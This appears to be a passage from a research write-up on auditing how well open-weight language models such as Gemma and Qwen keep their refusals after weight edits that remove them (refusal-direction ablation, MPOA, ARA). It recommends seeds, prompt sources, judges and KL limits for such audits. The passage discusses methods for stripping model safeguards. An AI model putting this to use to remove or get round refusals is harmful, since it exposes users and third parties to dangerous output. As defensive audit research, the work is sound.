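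The edited Gemma became incoherent when the injected vectors were strong, so the comparison uses a weaker injection than most of the paper's other experiments. Damage from an edit can also change the behavior under study. Repeating the experiment with a projected or norm-preserving edit would show whether the higher detection rate depends on the method used to remove refusal.

Edited models are also useful for testing defenses and detectors. Young published most of his edited models for this purpose, because rebuilding one from its recorded settings doesn't always produce exactly the same model. He withheld the five versions of Gemma-2-27B because Google's use policy may forbid sharing them.

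### What an audit should include

An audit that tried only the plain direction would have found Qwen3.8-27B fairly resistant, although MPOA removed most of its refusals. Young recommends testing at least one method based on a refusal direction and one optimization method that can make a higher-rank change, such as ARA. He also recommends at least two random seeds for each model and method. In his smallest pair of models, the newer model's refusal rate after ARA was 14.2 points higher than the older model's with one seed and no higher with another.

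Auditors should draw test prompts from more than one source, because the choice of source can reverse a comparison between models. After direction-based edits, Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than Gemma-2-27B's on malicious-code requests that Young compiled, but 6.8 points lower on the public prompt sets.

At least two automatic judges should score the answers, and people should check a sample. Young suggests that for each pair of models, people label 100 answers on which the judges disagree, or on which a judge disagrees with keyword matching. If the error rate is near 10%, 100 labels would estimate it to within about 6 percentage points. Young also suggests labeling 50 answers on which they agree, in case they share a mistake.

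An audit should report results at more than one limit on KL divergence, measure divergence over whole answers, and test capability. Young's protocol wouldn't cover randomly sampled answers, reasoning modes, or attacks that retrain the model. Even within its scope, it gives only an upper limit on how much refusal would remain after a determined person modified the model, as the public versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B show.
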